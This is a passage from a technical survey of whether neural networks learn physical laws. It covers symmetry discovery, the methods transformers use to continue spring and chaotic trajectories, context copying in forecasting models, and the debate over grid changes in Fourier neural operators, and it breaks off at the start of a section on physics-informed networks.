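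LieGAN recovered rotational symmetry from simulated pairs of bodies in nearly circular orbits. The generator it found had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. Yang and colleagues then built the discovered symmetry into a prediction network and tested it on orbits distributed differently from the training data. Its squared error was 0.000064, compared with 0.085 for an ordinary network and 0.0000095 for one with the exact symmetry. The ordinary network could fit its training data more closely, so its failure showed only on the differently distributed orbits.

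LieGAN also recovered a sevenfold rotation from artificial data and, from particle-collision data, the rotations and changes of velocity that make up the connected part of special relativity's Lorentz group. That part has six generators, but the researchers allowed seven, and LieGAN used the extra one for a uniform rescaling that isn't in the group. A researcher who didn't know the answer might have accepted the rescaling as a real symmetry. Like LieGG, LieGAN can't produce reflections from its generators. It also searches only for linear transformations, a limit that *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (2023) relaxes by first mapping the data to learned coordinates.

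A deeper problem is that the data may lack a symmetry that the law has. Gravity works the same way in every direction, but if every planet in a dataset started on the same side of its star, a discriminator could easily tell rotated orbits from the originals. Yang and colleagues prove that even a perfect discriminator cannot detect the correct rotations if the data are spread evenly over all the rotated versions of each example. They also prove that, under weaker assumptions, a partly correct symmetry still scores better than a wrong one.

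*LieStoNet* (2026) combines the two approaches for systems with random noise. It fits a network to the dynamics and then searches for symmetries of that fitted model. For any generator it finds, the paper gives a bound of the form

violation in the true system ≤ violation in the fitted model + C × (error of the fitted model)

where C depends on the generator, and the last error includes errors in the model's slopes. A generator can therefore be an exact symmetry of the fitted model and only an approximate one of the physical system.

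## Numerical methods transformers use to continue a trajectory

A network's weights can hold what it learned about symmetry or energy, but not the stiffness of a spring that wasn't in its training data. The network has to infer that stiffness from the start of the trajectory, called the context, while its weights stay fixed, which is known as in-context learning. The transformers trained on orbits had a similar task, and the amount of context they could use affected how precisely they encoded force. For a simple oscillator, researchers have tried to identify the calculation a transformer uses to continue the trajectory.

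### Three ways to take one step

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained small transformers on a weight on a spring. Its acceleration is −ω²x − 2γv, where x is the displacement, v is the velocity, ω sets the frequency and γ the damping. If s stands for the pair (x, v), the law is

ds/dt = As, with A = [0, 1; −ω², −2γ]

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. Each series had its own frequency and time step Δt, and the network received only positions and velocities.

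Researchers considered three standard methods for getting from one state to the next. Each would require the network to calculate an intermediate, a quantity that is neither an input nor an output.

| Method | Next state | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Weighted sum of several past states and their rates of change | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | s + AΔt s + (AΔt)²s/2 + …, up to a chosen power | Powers of AΔt |
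| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt) s | e^(AΔt) |

The matrix exponential is the Taylor expansion with all its infinitely many terms, so it is exact for any time step. For an undamped spring with ω = 1 and Δt = 0.1, it is

e^(AΔt) = [cos 0.1, sin 0.1; −sin 0.1, cos 0.1] = [0.9950, 0.0998; −0.0998, 0.9950]

A weight at rest at x = 1 therefore moves to x = 0.9950 and v = −0.0998. The table compares this with a Taylor expansion up to the third power and with a common two-step method, which adds Δt times the difference between 3/2 of the current rate of change and 1/2 of the previous one.

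| Method | x and v after Δt = 0.1 | x and v after Δt = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 0.9950, −0.1002 | 0.788, −5.985 |
| Taylor, third power | 0.9950, −0.0998 | −3.500, 1.500 |
| Matrix exponential | 0.9950, −0.0998 | −0.990, −0.141 |

The three methods are almost interchangeable for the short step, but only the matrix exponential works for the long one. Kantamneni and colleagues used time steps of up to a whole period (about 6.28 here), so the two approximate methods would have failed on much of their undamped data.

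### Four criteria from a simpler task

To decide what would count as evidence for a method, they first studied linear regression. Each series had a hidden number w, and the network received pairs x and y = wx and had to predict y for a new x. (An undamped spring poses the same problem if y is the acceleration, with w = −ω².)

A network can solve this task without computing w. Given x₁ = 0.2, y₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.6, it could find w = y₁/x₁ = 0.5 and multiply by x₂ to get 0.3. It could also find x₂/x₁ = 3 and multiply by y₁, which gives 0.3 as well. The criteria are meant to tell whether a network uses a particular intermediate:

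1. A probe can recover the intermediate from the network's activations.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. A reverse probe, which predicts the activations from the intermediate, explains most of the variation in some layer.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

Kantamneni and colleagues call the first two correlational, the third weakly causal and the fourth strongly causal. But the third is also correlational, because it doesn't involve changing anything in the network.

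Twenty-five transformers, with one to five layers and 2 to 32 activations per position, were trained on the regression task. The larger ones usually encoded w, and the smaller ones often didn't. Attempts to set w to 0.5 in every series changed the outputs as intended in only 4 of the 25 networks and partly succeeded in another 5. A few networks seemed to encode the square of w, and their outputs after the attempted change corresponded to a mixture of 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same square.

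### The evidence for the matrix exponential

They then trained 25 transformers of the same sizes on 5,000 undamped series of 65 states, and others on damped series. Each cell below gives the result for undamped springs first, then for springs whose oscillations gradually die down.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe R² | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
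| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Most variation explained in a layer | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Networks passing the intervention | 0.44 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.72 / – |

For the intervention, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with those the reverse probe predicted from the intermediate alone. When the intermediate came from the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing. In a stricter test on two networks, the researchers changed the time step, recalculated the intermediate and inserted the resulting activations. The predictions matched the new time step best with the matrix exponential, even in the network that the other methods fitted best.

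The other two methods score fairly well on the first three criteria, but this may be a by-product of the network using the matrix exponential. When Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, the other methods' intermediates had probe and reverse-probe scores close to those in the real networks.

I think the phrase "matrix exponential" claims slightly more than the evidence shows.

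Any exact rule that multiplies the present state by a matrix must use the matrix exponential. The network needn't calculate an exponential, or even ω, because two successive steps are generally enough to solve for the matrix's four entries. *Test-Time Forecasting* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible way to find the matrix. It links a simplified form of attention to dynamic mode decomposition, a standard technique that finds the matrix M for which Ms(t) comes closest to s(t+1) over the whole context. For noise-free spring data, M is the matrix exponential.

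The law can be recovered from the matrix by dividing its lower-left entry by its upper-right one, which gives −ω². With ω = 2 and Δt = 0.05, for example, these entries are −0.1997 and 0.0499, and their ratio is −4. The position-only recurrence combined the spring's frequency ω with the time step Δt, but including velocities separates them.

The results for damped motion are much weaker. The three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variation in any layer. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may use a method they did not consider, or may need less precision because the motion dies away. They had also shortened the time steps to at most a thirteenth of a period, which makes approximate methods more competitive. Their data had no noise, and their transformers had only one attention head per layer.

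### What a single attention head can compute

An attention head combines earlier positions using positive weights that add up to 1. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this constraint by reducing a transformer to one head and an output multiplier, then giving it the last two positions of a lightly damped spring. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the two positions, and both weights must have the same sign.

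For a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, the exact recurrence has coefficients of −0.4352 and −0.9802, and the network reproduced the motion. At 500 N/m, the first coefficient is positive, and the network failed. The sign differs because, at 25 observations per second, the stiffer spring completes more than a quarter of a cycle between observations and the softer one completes less. The network would also fail on the spring recurrence from the first section, which has coefficients of 1.990008 and −1.

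Adding a second head removed the problem, because its output can have the opposite sign. The limit therefore doesn't apply to transformers in general, but it shows that a forecast can fail because the model's design can't express the rule.

Duthé and colleagues also tested two masses joined by springs, but showed the network the position of only one. The network needed four past positions to recover the system's two frequencies; three were too few. The system's state also has four quantities (two positions and two velocities), so the extra history makes up for the variables the network can't observe.

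### Reading transition probabilities from a language model

Liu, Boullé and colleagues had earlier tested whether a model trained on text could do something similar (*LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, 2024). They gave LLaMA-2, a language model from 2023, series of about a thousand three-digit numbers with no instructions. The model assigns a probability to every possible next digit, so the first digit divides the range into ten bins, the second divides each bin into ten, and the third divides each of those into ten. The researchers refined the most probable bins to obtain the model's full distribution for the next value.

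One test used the noisy logistic map, x(t+1) = f(x(t) + noise) with f(x) = 3.9x(1 − x), a chaotic model of population growth. The map multiplies small noise by its slope, 3.9(1 − 2x), so the noise almost disappears at x = 0.5 and roughly triples at x = 0.9. The transformer's predictions had about the right average and spread at different values of x. In most of the systems tested, the error fell as a power of the context length.

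This shows that the model extracts the statistics of an unfamiliar system, but "governing principles" in the title is a stronger claim. In random sequences with a few possible states, the error curves resembled those of a bigram model, which just counts how often one state follows another.

Brownian motion, in which each value is the last one plus a random step, is an exception. The prediction error stopped falling after about 100 values, which Liu, Boullé and colleagues attribute to the series moving into ranges it had not visited before. This should not affect a forecaster that had inferred the rule, because the random step follows the same distribution everywhere, but it would affect one that relied on what had followed similar values earlier in the series.

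### Copying from the context

A forecaster can also do well by copying. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) identified this behaviour in time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many kinds of series and then used on new ones without further training. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, turned it into an algorithm:

1. Take the last D values of the context.
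2. Find the earlier stretch of D values closest to them.
3. Copy whatever followed that stretch, and repeat the copied part if the forecast needs to be longer.

Zhang and Gilpin compared copying with six foundation models on 135 chaotic systems. With 512 values of context, copying had the lowest forecast error and best reproduced the long-run distribution of states. It needed about a millionth of the computation of Chronos, one of the better models. On measurements from coupled electronic circuits, its average error was 0.083, compared with 0.111 for Chronos. Two models did slightly better than copying on a turbulent flow, and Chronos did better when the context was short. Zhang and Gilpin think Chronos uses other strategies in that case, such as continuing a local trend.

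Copying also explains why errors fall with context length. A longer context is more likely to contain a close match, and the typical distance to the best match falls as

L^(−1/d)

where L is the context length and d is the fractal dimension of the set of states the system visits. If d is 2, four times as much context halves the error. The measured exponents had a correlation of about 0.85 with this prediction. So the power law in LLaMA-2's errors, and the improvement with longer histories that Song and colleagues found in Qwen3, are not in themselves evidence of an inferred law.

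Language models contain attention circuits, called induction heads, that could do the copying. After seeing A followed by B, an induction head predicts B the next time A appears. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several such heads could together match longer stretches, which would explain why training on text helps with predicting numbers. They did not trace the circuit in a forecasting model.

They also argue that a model that can't beat copying has arguably failed to learn the physics. This is reasonable for clean data. In a chaotic system, an error grows about 2.7-fold in each Lyapunov time, so a match that starts 1% off is useless after about 4.6 Lyapunov times. A forecaster with the right law and an initial error of 0.01% would stay useful for twice as long. Beating the copying algorithm is weaker evidence that a model has learned the physics, because a model could do so by averaging several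 good matches.

### Transfer operators

In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) found a strategy of this more elaborate kind. For each of 100 pairs of systems, they trained a two-layer transformer on one variable of one system and had it forecast the other. The forecasts beat simple baselines such as predicting the average.

A transfer operator gives the probability of moving from each region of the state space to each other region in one step. If a system has two regions and stays in its current one with probability 0.9, the operator is [0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 0.9], with eigenvalues 1 and 0.8. The eigenvector for 1 is the long-run distribution, and the eigenvalue 0.8 means that any imbalance between the regions shrinks by a fifth per step.

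Bao and colleagues estimated the operator implied by the transformer's predictions and compared it with the true one. The leading eigenvalues matched closely, so the network had captured the new system's main timescales. The network also seemed to use more past values for systems with more dimensions, although it saw only one variable of each. The researchers concluded that it reconstructs the hidden state from past values and then estimates the operator from how often states follow one another.

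This goes beyond copying the single best match, but it still falls short of a law. Counts of past transitions cover only the regions that the trajectory in the context has visited, whereas a differential equation also applies elsewhere. Errors also rose with the statistical difference between the training and test systems (a correlation of 0.72), so the strategy was not fully independent of the training system.

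### Where copying and inference disagree

Copying and inference give the same forecast on a series that keeps repeating, but they disagree when the future differs from everything in the context. Suppose the context shows a spring swinging between −1 and 1, and then someone releases the weight from x = 2. The next positions are 1.990 and 1.960. The closest earlier stretch is near the top of the old swing, so copying predicts about 0.98. The recurrence, with a coefficient inferred from the same context, correctly predicts 1.911.

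*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar test with a wave that grows and then shrinks. The end of the context resembles the beginning, where the wave was growing. Chronos did badly because it copied that growth. A variant, Chronos-Bolt, did much better by relying mainly on the recent past, which also doesn't require inferring a law.

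Copying is also difficult when a system's parameters drift. On a Lorenz system of this kind, *Noise Titration* (2026) reports squared errors of 83.8 for Chronos-2 and 78.6 for TimesFM, against 21.6 for a forecaster called FERN. The paper describes this as consistent with copying, though a model could fail here for other reasons. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested two foundation models on a food chain that can suddenly collapse. Neither predicted the collapse, but their long forecasts also failed when the food chain was safe, so the collapse itself may not have caused the failure.

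A forecast made by copying from the context must eventually repeat, which a chaotic system never does exactly. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) therefore argues that copying can't reproduce the defining features of chaos. Zhang and Gilpin reply that copying a long enough stretch gives nearly the right values for these features in any finite test. The difference between a copied forecast and true chaos is easier to detect when the context is short.

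Researchers can also change one parameter of the process that generates a series, keep the noise the same, and check whether the forecast changes to match. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) did this with Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. Both models seemed to preserve a wave's length, which they could also do by copying the input, but their forecasts did not match another coefficient over much of its range.

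Transformers trained specifically to solve differential equations from context don't necessarily learn a general method. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), such transformers stopped gaining precision at about four layers, and they did poorly when the equations' parameters, external forcing or starting conditions came from a different range than in training.

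The spring transformers provide some of the better evidence against copying. Kantamneni and colleagues trained transformers only on springs that oscillate as they die down, then tested them on overdamped springs, which return to rest without oscillating. The predictions were still accurate. An overdamped spring doesn't retrace its path, so the context contains no earlier cycle to copy, and a fitted oscillation would have the wrong shape. A matrix inferred from the context works for both kinds of spring. The test is most informative early in the motion, since almost any method looks accurate once the weight has nearly stopped. The transformers' success on unfamiliar frequencies is weak evidence against copying, because the context contains the new frequency.

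## Neural operators and changes of grid

The spring recurrence in the first section stopped working when the time step changed. Networks that predict fluids and other fields can have the same problem when the grid spacing changes, since they receive a field's values only at grid points. The equations of fluid flow do not depend on a grid, so a network that had learned them in a general form should give consistent answers on different grids.

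### Solution operators

A solution operator maps the specification of a problem to its solution, and both are functions, not lists of numbers. For Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of a viscous fluid, the operator takes the initial velocity at every position and gives the velocity at every position at a later time. For Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through porous rock, it takes the rock's permeability at every point and gives the pressure.

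With the exact operator, the grid determines only where the solution is sampled, so values sampled at 64 points and at 128 points agree wherever the points coincide. Most image networks don't have this property. Suppose a layer subtracts the value at each point's left neighbour from the value at its right neighbour. For a smooth field, making the grid twice as fine roughly halves this difference because the neighbours are half as far apart, so the same weights compute a different function.

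### Inside a Fourier layer

Neural operators avoid this by using weights that don't refer to grid points. The most widely used design is the Fourier neural operator (FNO), which Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*. It first expands the input at each point into a longer list of numbers, called channels. Their two-dimensional version has 32 channels and passes them through four Fourier layers, each of which works as follows:

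1. A Fourier transform rewrites each channel as a sum of waves, with one complex number for the size and phase of each wave.
2. The layer keeps the low frequencies (up to 12 in each direction) and discards the rest.
3. At each kept frequency k, it multiplies the 32 complex numbers by a learned 32 × 32 matrix, R(k).
4. An inverse transform turns the waves back into values on the grid.
5. A second path multiplies the layer's original 32 values at each point by another learned matrix, W, and adds the result.
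6. A nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, acts on every value.

In symbols, a layer turns the field v into

v_new(x) = σ(W v(x) + F⁻¹(R · F v)(x))

where F is the Fourier transform and σ is the nonlinear function. After the last layer, a small network converts the channels at each point into the output.

Each set of weights in R applies to one frequency, such as three cycles across the domain. Grids of 64 and 256 points can both represent three cycles, so the same weights work on both. W and σ act on each point separately, so they work on any grid.

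### The original claim

Zero-shot super-resolution means training a network only on coarse-grid data and using it on a finer grid. It would save much of the computation that fine simulations require. On a 256 × 256 grid, the FNO took 0.005 seconds to predict a flow that took a conventional solver 2.2 seconds.

Li and colleagues trained an FNO on 10,000 two-dimensional turbulent flows, recorded on a 64 × 64 grid at 20 points in time, and then ran it on a 256 × 256 grid at 80 points in time. The error on the coarse grid was 8.2%. For the fine grid, they show an example as an image but report no error.

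They also report nearly constant errors across many resolutions for Burgers' equation and Darcy flow, but in those experiments they trained and tested at the same resolution each time. The experiments show that the method works about equally well on each grid, but they don't test whether weights learned on one grid work on another.

### How squaring mixes up frequencies

The weakness is in the last step of the layer. A nonlinear function creates frequencies that weren't in its input, and the grid may be too coarse to represent them. Squaring is the simplest example:

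cos²(3x) = ½ + ½ cos(6x)

As in the image classifiers, aliasing makes frequency 6 look like frequency 2 on a grid of 8 points, but a grid of 16 points represents it correctly.

Now suppose the next layer keeps only frequencies 0 to 3, multiplies each by 1, and has no second path. On 8 points, it receives values that match ½ + ½ cos(2x) and keeps both terms. On 16 points, it receives ½ + ½ cos(6x) and removes the cosine term. The table gives the layer's output, before any further nonlinearity, at points shared by both grids.

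| Position x | Output on 8 points | Output on 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| π/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| π/2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3π/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The weights and the input function are the same in both columns. Changing the weight at frequency 2 wouldn't solve the problem, because cos²(x) really does contain a wave of frequency 2, and cos²(x) and cos²(3x) have exactly the same values on 8 points.

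A network with many channels can learn to compensate for aliasing on its training grid. Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025), in *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, point out that this compensation becomes an error on a finer grid, where the aliasing no longer occurs. Squaring a signal with frequencies up to K produces frequencies up to 2K, so they recommend keeping fewer than N/2 Fourier modes when training on N points. This count includes positive and negative frequencies, so the highest kept frequency is below about N/4, and the grid can still represent twice that frequency.

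This only reduces the problem, because the second path, W, carries every frequency in the input to the nonlinear function, including those that the Fourier path discards. In the example, cos(3x) could still reach the squaring step through W. A more thorough remedy is to compute the nonlinear function on a finer temporary grid, remove the frequencies that the original grid can't represent, and then return to that grid. For squaring, doubling the number of points is enough. Functions with sharp corners create waves of arbitrarily high frequency, so some aliasing remains however fine the temporary grid is.

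### Convergence and unseen detail

Many neural operators are discretization invariant, meaning that their output approaches a fixed limit as the input function is sampled on finer and finer grids. *Emulating spatially extended systems using Fourier Neural Operator* (Poccianti and Fanelli, 2026) describes zero-shot super-resolution as an "immediate consequence" of this property.

In *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, Subedi and Tewari (2026) explain why zero-shot super-resolution isn't possible. Discretization invariance concerns the grid on which the network receives its input, whereas super-resolution also requires correct outputs at points where the training data had no outputs. The limit that the network's outputs approach as the grid becomes finer also need not match the behavior of the physical system. Even an FNO with random weights, which has learned nothing,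 can approach a limit.

They prove that super-resolution can be impossible even for a very simple operator, which multiplies a fixed function f by one number computed from the input:

G(v)(y) = f(y) ∫ x v(x) dx

The function f is +1 or −1 at each grid point, chosen independently. A single training example reveals all the signs on the training grid, so a learner can be perfect there. It learns nothing about the signs at the new points. If the inputs lie between a and 1 and the test grid is m times as fine, then for any learning method there is an operator of this kind for which the expected squared error is at least

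(a²/4)(1 − 1/m)

For example, if the input is 1 everywhere, the integral is ½ and every output is ½ or −½. The safest guess at an unseen point is 0, with a squared error of ¼. Doubling the grid makes half the points unseen, so the average error is 1/8, which is what the formula gives for a = 1 and m = 2.

The construction is artificial, because in the proof the signs are random only at rational positions and the candidate operators are identical everywhere else. A sensor that averaged over even a tiny interval would give the same reading for all of them. But smooth functions can also go undetected on a grid. A wave of exactly N cycles can be zero at all N points of a training grid, so the data would not show it.

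The positive result in the paper limits how large such a hidden wave can be. It assumes that both the true and the predicted outputs are Hölder continuous:

|w(y₁) − w(y₂)| ≤ c |y₁ − y₂|^α

where α is between 0 and 1, and can equal 1. If α is 1, the slope can't exceed c, so a hidden wave of N cycles per unit length can't be taller than c/(2πN). With c = 1 and 16 points, that is 0.01. For uniform grids in d dimensions, with N training points in each direction, the bound is

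test error ≤ 2 × (error on the training grid) + 8c² d^α / N^(2α)

The derivation compares each new point with the nearest training point. The prediction and the truth can each change only a little over that distance. The last term depends on the training grid and doesn't grow as the test grid becomes finer. When α is 1, doubling the training resolution divides this term by four.

Solutions of many equations satisfy the condition, including Darcy flow away from the boundary when the permeability stays within fixed limits. The condition on the network is harder to guarantee. Large weights at high frequencies can make an FNO's output vary faster, and training on a coarse grid doesn't directly penalise oscillations between grid points. Duruisseaux and colleagues compare this to fitting points near a parabola with a polynomial of degree 20, which can pass through every point but swing wildly between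 them.

A network can also have a small total error and still get the fine detail wrong. Suppose the true field is cos(x) + 0.01 cos(20x) and the network predicts cos(x). The overall error is 1%, but the network has missed the wave of frequency 20 completely. The bound allows this because it limits only the total error.

Subedi and Tewari's experiments cover only cases that lack the required smoothness. They trained FNOs on 128 points for two tasks. One used the random signs from the proof, and the other used Burgers' equation without viscosity, which produces shocks, or abrupt jumps in velocity.

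| Test grid | Relative error, random signs | Relative error, Burgers' equation |
|---|---|---|
| 128 points | 0.007 | 0.058 |
| 256 points | 0.961 | 0.161 |
| 512 points | 1.233 | 0.205 |

The errors for random signs are close to 1.00 and 1.22, the values expected if the predictions at unseen points were about the right size but unrelated to the true values. Predicting zero at those points would have given lower errors of 0.71 and 0.87. On Burgers' equation, the network still captured most of the solution, and the new errors were concentrated near the shocks.

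### Darcy flow, Burgers' equation and turbulence

The most systematic experiments are in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues, 2025). They used simulations of Darcy flow, Burgers' equation and turbulent Navier–Stokes flow from the public collection PDEBench.

A finer grid samples the existing waves more densely and usually also adds waves that the coarse grid couldn't represent. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested these two effects separately. To test interpolation, they filtered all the Darcy data to remove frequencies above 8 and varied only the number of grid points. When the test grid differed from the training grid, the FNOs produced waves above frequency 8, although neither the training nor the test data contained any.

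The extrapolation test kept the grid at 128 points in each direction and changed the filter. An FNO trained on frequencies up to 8 made large errors at higher frequencies, and the errors grew as the test filter moved further from the training filter. The same two patterns appeared for the other equations.

These failures are different kinds of evidence about whether the network has learned a physical law. The interpolation failure shows that it computes different functions on different grids. The extrapolation test is more like the out-of-distribution tests in earlier sections, because the equation has the same form at every scale, so anyone who knew it could calculate the finer waves. However, Darcy's equation multiplies the permeability by the slope of the pressure, so filtered fields no longer satisfy it exactly. A network trained on them learns a slightly different relationship, so its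 failure on the full range of frequencies is less informative about the law.

Finally, they changed the grid and the frequencies together, as a user would. The table gives the mean squared errors for Darcy flow in units of 0.0001, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 × 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
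| 64 × 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 × 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Every network did best on its own training grid. For the one trained on 16 × 16 points, the squared error was 5.6 times as large on the finest grid as on its own, which makes the typical error about 2.4 times as large. For the network trained on the finest grid, the error grew by an even larger factor on the coarsest grid, where it had no new detail to predict. Both increases are substantial, but the predictions weren't useless. The Darcy results don't contradict the bound above either. With c = 1 and α = 1, the bound would allow an additional error of 0.0625 for a 16 × 16 training grid, about 30 times the largest value in the table.

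For the other two equations, the paper reports that error varies across test grids by a factor of 2 (Burgers) and a factor of 10 (Navier–Stokes). These figures need some caution, because its factor of 1 for Darcy flow doesn't match the table.

A conventional solver's errors also depend on the grid, even though it is programmed with the correct equation. Grid dependence alone therefore isn't evidence that a network hasn't learned the law. But a solver's error generally shrinks on a finer grid, whereas these networks' errors grew when the grid became finer than the one they had trained on.

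### Attempted remedies

Sakarvadia and colleagues tried several remedies, including a training penalty for violating the known equation. The penalty raised the test error at every weight they tried, and larger weights raised it more. They suspect that the combined objective is hard to optimise.

Another remedy limits the network to a fixed range of frequencies. In 2023, Francesca Bartolucci and others proposed "representation equivalent" neural operators, a framework for avoiding aliasing. The values on the grid should fully determine the continuous function at every stage, which fails when squaring turns frequency 6 into an apparent frequency 2. The convolutional neural operator, a design of this kind, accurately reproduced the Darcy frequencies up to 8. Above that, its output dropped sharply, as intended, so it avoided false detail but did not supply the missing detail. On the turbulent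 flow, where most of the energy is at low frequencies, it had lower errors on average than the FNO.

Replacing only the FNO's nonlinear functions with versions that reduce aliasing didn't fix its Darcy predictions. Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that the model fails mainly because data on a new grid are unlike the training data, not just because its layers cause aliasing.

Training on several resolutions together worked. A mixture of mostly coarse data and a few fine examples kept errors low on all four grids, and for Darcy flow the mixed dataset took up 0.02 gigabytes instead of 0.54. But training on only two resolutions improved results mainly on those two and gave no consistent gain on the others. If the network had learned an operator that didn't depend on the grid, results on the other resolutions should have improved too.

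### The defence of neural operators

Duruisseaux and colleagues, including Anandkumar, an author of the original FNO paper, reject the general conclusion. They attribute the most visible errors, stripes across the predicted pressure, to a software bug. The complex numbers that describe a field's waves must have a certain symmetry for the field's values to be real numbers. On some combinations of graphics processor and software, the inverse transform handled this symmetry incorrectly, particularly when the number of grid points was a power of two.

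They also say that the experiments kept slightly too many frequencies for the coarse training grid and left out padding, which extends the domain so that its edges don't have to match. After correcting the code and these settings, they trained an FNO on 16 × 16 Darcy data and ran it on 128 × 128 points. The resulting images show no stripes. They report that Sakarvadia and colleagues also got cleaner predictions after rerunning their experiments with the corrected code.

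The bug probably explains the stripes, but it's unlikely to explain all the errors. Sakarvadia and colleagues repeated the Darcy test on six kinds of hardware, including an ordinary processor and an Apple chip. The size of the error varied widely, but the predictions departed from the true spectrum above frequency 8, the highest frequency in the training data, on all six. They also varied the number of kept frequencies and found false high-frequency waves at every setting. The turbulent flow test used grids of 255 and 510 points, which aren't powers of two. Duruisseaux and colleagues themselves say that high-frequency discrepancies remain after their corrections, and that errors may still increase on finer grids.

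They also argue that poor results on a 16 × 16 grid don't refute the theory behind neural operators. They cite an analysis by Julius Berner and others, which splits the error on a new grid into three parts: the lowest error the design could achieve, the discretization error of the training grid, and that of the test grid. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the last two vanish as both grids become finer, but a 16 × 16 grid is far from that limit.

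They also consider multi-resolution training a normal way to train a neural operator, not a remedy for its failure, and note that other groups had already used it. In one of Berner's experiments, training on mixed resolutions improved a neural operator's predictions on resolutions it hadn't seen, while a conventional network did poorly. This conflicts with the two-resolution result above, although the experiments were designed differently.

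The disagreement is therefore narrower than the titles and abstracts suggest. Both sides accept that a coarse-trained FNO can lose accuracy on a finer grid and that training on several grids helps. They disagree about how much of the loss carefully chosen settings can prevent. An error table for the corrected FNO on all three equations would do much to settle this.

### What the spectral weights can reveal

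An FNO has a separate matrix for each frequency, so for the heat equation one could in principle read the physics directly from the weights. On a periodic domain, the equation's solution operator multiplies each wave of frequency k by e^(−Dk²t), where D is the diffusion rate and t is the time. If Dt = 0.1, the factors are 0.905 at frequency 1, 0.407 at frequency 3 and 0.027 at frequency 6. A single Fourier layer with one channel, no second path and no nonlinear function would match the operator exactly if its weights R(k) equalled these factors.

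The second path multiplies every frequency by W, so the layer's total factor is W + R(k) at the kept frequencies and W alone at the others. If training left W at 0.2, the correct weights R(k) would be 0.705 at frequency 1 and 0.207 at frequency 3. Neither weight equals the physical factor at its frequency, even though the layer as a whole treats both waves correctly. If the layer kept only frequencies up to 3, it would also multiply frequency 6 by 0.2 instead of the correct 0.027.

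A full FNO has four layers and dozens of channels. Reordering the channels in the same way throughout the network changes the matrices but not the predictions, so individual weights have no fixed physical meaning. An FNO can also produce higher frequencies than those its layers keep. Li and colleagues found that keeping 12 frequencies in each direction was enough for all their two-dimensional tasks. For one flow, cutting the true solution off at 20 frequencies caused an error of about 2%, while an FNO that kept only 12 had an error of 1% or less. Its nonlinear functions and final conversion step supplied the higher frequencies.

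Duruisseaux and colleagues suggest choosing the number of kept frequencies by finding where most of the data's energy lies. This is a sensible starting point, but frequencies with little energy can still matter. PDE-Refiner showed that errors in weak short waves can eventually spoil a long rollout.

A more informative test would compare the whole network's effect on each frequency with the equation's. A researcher could add a small wave to the input, measure how every frequency in the output changes, and repeat the test with an accurate solver. For the heat equation, each input wave should change only the output wave of the same frequency, by the factor above. For Burgers' equation, the response would also spread to other frequencies and depend on the existing flow, so the researcher would need to test many starting flows. Repeating the comparison on two grids would show whether the network's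 response depends on the grid.

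## Internal features of physics-informed networks and large simulation models

A neural operator learns what an equation does from examples. The designer of a physics-informed neural network (PINN) instead writes the equation into the loss function, so the network doesn't have to discover the law. It is less obvious what a PINN contains after training, so researchers have examined its weights and activations. They have used some of the same tools on Walrus, a PDE foundation model trained only on simulations.

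### The training score of a PINN

The convection equation,

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

moves a shape along at speed β without changing it. If the shape starts as sin x on a loop of length 2π, the solution is u = sin(x − βt). A PINN for this problem is a function û(x, t) that takes a position and a time and outputs a value. Training minimises

mean of (û(x, 0) − sin x)² + λ × mean of (∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x)² + mean of (û(0, t) − û(2π, t))²

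The first term penalises a wrong starting shape. The second, with weight λ, penalises violations of the equation at a chosen set of points, and the quantity in its brackets is called the residual. The third penalises a mismatch between the two ends of the loop. Software computes the slopes exactly from the network's formula, so training doesn't need simulated data.

The network learns one solution. It has no input for the starting shape or for β, so changing either one requires retraining, unless the designer adds it as an extra input. The equation appears in the training loss, but the network itself may only be a good fit to the curve sin(x − βt). The useful questions are whether it represents the right solution and, if so, how.

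### Small penalties and wrong solutions

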